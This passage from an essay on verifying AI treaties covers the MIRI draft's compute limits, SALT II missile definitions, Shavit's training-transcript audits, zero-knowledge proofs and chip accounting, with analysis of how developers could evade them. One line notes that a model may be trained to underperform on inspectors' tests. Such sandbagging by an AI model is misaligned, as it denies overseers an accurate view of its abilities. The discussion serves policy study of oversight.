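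A more useful form would ask for the exact starting checkpoint, released or not, and for every model whose outputs went into the training data. The current form already asks for a cryptographic hash, a short code that identifies a file, of the finished model where one is available. A hash of the starting checkpoint would let an inspector confirm later that the developer had handed over the right file, and a weight test could then check the claimed ancestry. For compute, Erben and colleagues suggest comparing hardware-based and architecture-based estimates, protecting whistleblowers and monitoring large computing clusters. None of these checks would reveal an undeclared teacher model whose answers the developer had bought through someone else's account.

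## Treaty proposals that limit a model or its successors

AI laws in the EU and the US mostly rely on developers to report their own training, but governments that suspect each other of cheating would want to check for themselves. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) contains an early draft of a worldwide moratorium, based on principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a US non-profit, published a more detailed draft in November 2025. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), building superhuman AI with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, and the draft is an example of how governments could prohibit it.

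### The limits in the MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. It would limit the compute of each training run:

| Compute of the run | Post-training | Other training |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report needed | No report needed |
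| 10²² to 10²³ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring |
| 10²³ to 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Approval and monitoring |
| Over 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited | Prohibited |

Any further training of a model that existed before the treaty counts as post-training, even if the developer is continuing to pretrain it. People could keep using existing models, including the 50 to 100 trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many of those have public weights, and Scher and colleagues think governments can't stop people from using them but can stop large modifications.

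The post-training limit would have blocked much of the added training that DeepSeek, Moonshot and Cursor did. Assuming 6 FLOP per active parameter per token, the added pretraining took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP for V3.1, 2.1 × 10²³ for V3.2 and 2.9 × 10²⁴ for Kimi K2.5. Even on the lowest estimate of Cursor's share, the added training for Composer 2 was nearly nine times the limit.

For a training run above 10²² FLOP, the developer would have to give the coalition's technical body supervised access to all the training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, which could use only techniques on an approved list. The technical body could ask for checkpoints at any time, test them, and order a pause if the model's abilities looked dangerous.

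The draft would also regulate chips. Within 120 days, every cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. If inspectors suspected a secret site, the host country would have to let them in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. But these inspections need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the US and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. To partly make up for this, the draft relies on each country's own intelligence gathering and on asylum for whistleblowers. As a last resort, it allows sabotage or military strikes against AI hardware.

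### Testing the limit on R1

DeepSeek reported about 147,000 GPU-hours for R1-Zero, R1 and the data used to train R1. At 989 trillion operations per second per chip, of which the chips achieved a fraction U, the total is

C = 147,000 × 3,600 × (989 × 10¹²) × U ≈ 5.2 × 10²³ × U

| Assumed U | Basis | Total FLOP | Status as a single run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | V3's pretraining | 1.8 × 10²³ | Prohibited |
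| 7% | R1-Zero, averaging 16,000 tokens per answer | 3.7 × 10²² | Needs approval |
| 1.75% | R1-Zero, averaging 4,000 tokens per answer | 9.2 × 10²¹ | No report needed |

The two lower estimates are more realistic for RL, so the limit would probably have allowed the training that raised V3-Base's AIME score fivefold. The inspectors could still have stopped a run above 10²² FLOP, for example by leaving GRPO off the list of approved techniques.

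The figure of 147,000 GPU-hours also covers several runs, and the draft limits each run separately. At 35% utilization, R1-Zero alone would have exceeded the limit, at 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP, while all the training for R1 would have been under it. The draft does not explicitly add successive runs together. A developer could train the same model in a hundred successive runs of just under 10²² FLOP each, almost 10²⁴ in total, without reporting anything, although inspectors at a declared facility might notice.

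A fixed limit also weakens as methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for three years, 10²³ FLOP would achieve what now takes 2.7 × 10²⁴, which is most of the compute DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose models significantly more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban may be the hardest part to enforce, since a few people with ordinary computers can do some of the research.

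### Distillation under the draft

No article mentions distillation, so a student model's training would count like any other. Fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model on R1's 800,000 examples, or about 4 billion tokens, takes

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10⁹) ≈ 7.7 × 10²⁰ FLOP

per pass. That is 8% of the level at which reporting starts. By Scher and colleagues' own estimate, 16 H100s can do 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so the largest unmonitored cluster could complete the pass in about 13 hours.

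The technical body could refuse to approve distillation in training runs of 10²² FLOP or more, but the list of approved techniques doesn't apply to smaller runs. The ban on research into cheaper training might cover new distillation methods, but existing methods are public.

The hardware rule gives better protection against changes to the largest public models. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, and DeepSeek-V3 takes up about 1,340 at two bytes per weight, not counting the extra memory needed for training. Training all its weights in the ordinary way would require a larger cluster, which would have to be in a monitored facility. Compressing the model or training only an adapter would reduce the memory needed.

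### Checking the model

A treaty could limit particular models. Each government would register its models, let inspectors test them, and promise to run only versions that had passed.

The register would contain a hash of each set of weights, which is a short code calculated from the file. The same file always gives the same hash, and in practice nobody can construct a different file that matches it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes how inspectors could use hashes to confirm that the model they tested is the one in use. A protected part of the chip calculates the hash of the weights and the program running them, then signs it with a secret key. The inspectors compare the signed hash from the test with one from the system in use.

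In 2024, Nvidia's version of this protection worked on only one chip at a time, but V3 needs at least 17 H100s just to hold its weights. Scher and Thiergart also doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a government with physical access to them.

Even with perfect hardware, a mismatched hash would show an inspector only that the weights had changed, not how the model's abilities had. Changing one bit of one weight produces a hash as different from the old one as an unrelated model's would be. Rounding every weight to a lower precision changes almost the whole file but often leaves the model's abilities nearly intact. R1-Zero's training also changed the file, and it turned a weak reasoner into a strong one. Cursor can release several improved checkpoints of Composer a day, and each would have to be registered and, under a strict treaty, tested again.

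Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a secure record of every modification, so that an inspector could check whether two models differ by only a few changes. This would help with last-minute fixes before a release. But the number and size of changes are poor predictors of their effect.

The tests are also imperfect, partly because a developer may train a model to underperform on them. Scher and Thiergart think inspectors could detect some undeclared models from their effects on the economy, but probably not models that a government used only for AI research or hacking. Scher and colleagues would have preferred to base their limits on ability, but they chose compute because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained.

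### How SALT II defined a new missile

A less strict register would allow small updates and require new tests only for a substantially different model. Arms control negotiators faced a similar problem in the 1970s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to limit new intercontinental missiles while continuing to maintain and improve the ones they had. Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed the resulting agreement, the second Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty (SALT II), in June 1979. In January 1980, Carter asked for the Senate to delay considering it, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*. The treaty never entered into force, but its definitions are still useful.

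The text of the *United States-Soviet Union Treaty on the Limitation of Strategic Offensive Arms* permits "modernization and replacement" but allows each side only one new type of intercontinental missile, which has to be a light one. A missile is a new type if it differs from every missile tested by 1 May 1979 in any of these respects:

- the number of stages
- solid or liquid fuel in any stage
- length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight, by more than 5%

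Throw-weight is the combined weight of a missile's warheads and the equipment that releases them and helps them get past defences. Under this rule, a side could replace a 20-metre missile with a 21-metre one, but a 22-metre missile would count as a new type. Missiles that became lighter because they carried fewer warheads were an exception. The 5% rule also applied to a side's one permitted new missile once the side had launched it 25 times or begun to deploy it.

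These measurements were useful because they are physically related to what a missile can do. A heavier payload or a longer range generally requires more fuel, and therefore a larger missile. A country also has to fly a missile to be confident that it works, and the other side can watch the flight. The treaty relied on each side's own satellites and sensors to check compliance, and prohibited deliberate concealment.

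A model's dimensions have no such connection to its abilities. V3-Base and R1-Zero have identical dimensions, with the same number of weights in tables of the same shape, yet R1-Zero scored five times as high on AIME 2024. A rule based on architecture would have flagged V3.2-Exp, whose new attention mechanism left its scores about the same. Applying the 5% limit to training compute would not work either. R1-Zero and R1 together would have just exceeded it in GPU-hours, at 5.5%, but were probably far below it in FLOP. A developer can also test a new model inside a building, where satellites cannot observe the test.

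The missile rules also left guidance off the list of features that defined a new type, so either side could make a missile much more accurate without creating a new type. Post-training a model is more like improving a missile's guidance than building a larger rocket.

Another SALT II rule would transfer better to AI. If a side had tested a type of launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted as having such a missile, whatever was inside. An AI treaty could similarly treat every copy of a base model as being as capable as the best model anyone had openly made from it. Under such a rule, every copy of V3-Base would have counted as a strong reasoning model from January 2025. Inspectors would not need to examine each copy, but the base model's assumed capability would rise only after someone had published a better descendant.

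### Checking the lineage

Inspectors who can't judge a change from the finished weights could examine how the developer made it. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposes a way to do this without handing the model to a rival government. (Chinchilla is a language model from DeepMind.) It has four steps:

1. At random times, software built into the chips copies the weights in their memory and stores a hash of them.
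2. The developer keeps a training transcript containing the settings, the data in the order used, and regular checkpoints.
3. Inspectors pick some pairs of neighbouring checkpoints and repeat the training between them.
4. They compare the result with the recorded checkpoint and accept it if the distance between the two is below a small limit, ε. The limit can't be zero, because chips round numbers slightly differently each time.

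Inspectors can save computation by repeating only part of the run. Suppose a transcript has 1,000 segments and the developer has faked 100 of them. If the inspectors repeat 20 segments chosen at random, they have an 88% chance of including at least one fake. If the developer faked only one, the chance is 2%. Inspectors therefore also need to look for suspicious-looking segments, but researchers have already found ways to fool early versions of such tests. Shavit leaves a provably secure version as an open problem.

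A developer could cheat by reporting one long training run as several short ones, each starting where the last one stopped. Shavit would prevent this by requiring every run to start from random weights generated by a known formula. That works for a model trained from scratch, but any honest transcript of Composer 2 would fail because the model started from Kimi K2.5. A treaty that allowed derivative models would need to require the hash of each starting checkpoint to match the end of an earlier transcript. Moonshot would then have to supply the transcript for Kimi K2.5, and Cursor the one for the training it added to make Composer 2.

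Shavit suggests that developers register a hash of their training data before they start, so that they can't invent a convenient dataset later. This is difficult with RL because the model generates much of the data during the run, so the developer can't register the full dataset beforehand. Inspectors could repeat an update using the recorded attempts, but they would also have to establish that the model generated them, since a developer could otherwise secretly add answers from a stronger teacher model.

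Small runs are also much harder to detect. Shavit calculates that, with ten million advanced chips worldwide, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year to have a 90% chance of detecting a prohibited run of about 10²⁵ FLOP within 30 days. At 1,000 chips per inspector, that takes 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 at the International Atomic Energy Agency in 2021. The number of inspections needed is roughly inversely proportional to the size of the run, so enforcing the MIRI draft's post-training limit of 10²³ FLOP this way would take about 23,000 inspectors. Permanent monitoring at a smaller number of large sites, as the draft proposes, looks more practical.

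### Cryptographic proofs of training

Inspectors might not need to repeat the training if the developer could prove it had followed the declared procedure. A zero-knowledge proof is a calculation that shows that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, June 2026) proposes a design for using such proofs with very large models.

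The developer first publishes hashes of the model's architecture, starting weights and data. During training, it also publishes hashes of intermediate results, while the inspectors' device records hashes of the messages passing between machines. The inspectors then choose a training step. The developer repeats it and produces a proof that the declared procedure leads to the published and recorded hashes. The same proofs could be used during the run to enforce a rule, such as a cap on total compute.

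Earlier estimates were that such proofs would cost about 500,000 times as much as the training. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect them to add only 2% to 10% to the training cost, or $2 million to $10 million for a $100 million run, because the developer would prove only selected steps. Most of this money would be spent on making the chips give exactly the same result every time. These are estimates for a system that nobody has built, and 13 research and engineering problems are still open. A working prototype would take about three years.

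The design also covers only the pretraining of dense models, in which every weight is active for every token. This excludes mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, Kimi K2 and gpt-oss-120b. RL is another planned extension. If the first version works on schedule, it could establish the origin of a dense base model in 2029, but not yet how its owner had since trained it with RL.

Even a complete transcript covers only the run that produced it, so a developer could hand over a flawless record of one model while training another elsewhere. If the training data included a teacher model's answers, the transcript would list them but might not identify their source.

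### Checking what the chips are doing

Inspectors have to account for how chips are used to rule out a successor model trained in secret. Scher and Thiergart describe a method they call compute accounting, in which a data centre declares all its work and inspectors verify enough of it to show that too few chip-hours remain for a prohibited training run. Inspectors can repeat some of the work in a data centre that both sides trust, and use measurements of power and network traffic as supporting evidence.

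Inspectors would have little margin for error. A data centre with 10,000 chips provides 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. The whole R1 project used 2% of that, so inspectors who had verified 98% of the data centre's work could still miss a project of the same size.

Inspectors could also try to make training physically impractical. Ordinary large-scale training requires chips to exchange huge tables of numbers after every step, whereas a model answering users mostly receives and sends text. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips into units of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each unit and very slow ones to the outside, so that the units could serve users but could not train a large model together.

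This distinction is less clear in RL, because much of the work is inference, or running the model to produce text. The chips that generate the model's attempts mainly need to receive weight updates, which Cursor compresses to a few gigabytes. Five gigabytes take 1.6 seconds to send at 25 gigabits per second, the speed above which the MIRI draft treats separate machines as a networked cluster. A limit of 10 megabits per second would increase that to 67 minutes, while still allowing about 300,000 tokens of text per second (at four bytes each). If an update of that size followed each of R1-Zero's 10,400 steps, the transfers alone would take almost 16 months. A developer could update the weights less often, but training would probably be less efficient.

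Shavit's memory snapshots might detect RL more directly. A chip that only serves users keeps the same weights until the company releases a new version, but during R1-Zero's main run, the weights changed about every 69 seconds. If repeated snapshots of a supposed chatbot kept producing new hashes, inspectors would have good reason to ask for the training records.

Generating synthetic data is much harder to detect. When R1 generates solutions for a student model, its weights stay fixed, and the chips do the same computation as they would for a paying customer with the same questions. Only the later use of the text differs, so inspectors would need records of who requested the answers and where they went, which would include a great deal of private and commercial information. The text could then be used to train a small model on hardware exempt from monitoring.

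Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the creation of a new model is much easier to detect than dangerous uses of an existing one. In August 2025, they concentrated on training because they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer when used in research. By December, DeepSeek was using its own models to create thousands of training tasks for V3.2. If governments wait longer, more of the work of developing a successor will look like ordinary use of its predecessor.

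### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is cost, since developers would have to store terabytes of checkpoints, interrupt their chips to record snapshots, and pay for repeated calculations. Shavit thinks companies would accept an extra 1% far more readily than 20%. The MIRI draft would require a much larger sacrifice, because it would also stop most advanced AI development and its benefits, possibly for decades. Scher and colleagues accept this to avoid what they consider at least a 10% risk of human extinction. A government that thinks the risk is far smaller would probably reject the draft's limits, but might still want some of its inspections in a milder treaty.

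Secrecy may be a greater obstacle between rivals. The draft forbids inspectors to remove data from a site and promises that governments won't get access to models they didn't train. But it also requires the technical body to share any compliance-relevant information it receives with the US and China, and doesn't clearly exempt training code or technical details. American and Chinese companies could reasonably fear that their methods would reach competitors in the other country. Shavit proposes giving inspectors only hashes at first and running the tests on an isolated cluster that both sides trust. Zero-knowledge proofs would reveal even less, but neither system exists yet at the necessary scale. Scher and Thiergart point out that physical access can often replace missing technology, but physical access brings back the problem of secrecy.

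A third difficulty is that no treaty can recall weights that people have already downloaded. Scher and colleagues reply that a limit on large clusters still restricts what people can make from those weights. This is persuasive for a model like Composer 2, which took a large company and a great many chips. It is less persuasive for the smaller models distilled from R1, or for a patient group with 16 chips. R1-Zero's 101,000 GPU-hours would take 16 chips about nine months, if the model fit in their memory.

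Stolen weights cause the same trouble, and inspectors may not know the copy exists. Shavit concedes that once someone had trained a prohibited model, people could copy it undetected, and treats preventing this as a separate problem. Scher and Thiergart recommend keeping the weights of powerful models in a few closely guarded data centres, protected from the developer's staff as well as outsiders. The MIRI draft could make theft easier, because each checkpoint sent to the technical body is another copy to guard. The draft also allows checkpoints to be tested at the developer's monitored facility, which would avoid creating those copies.
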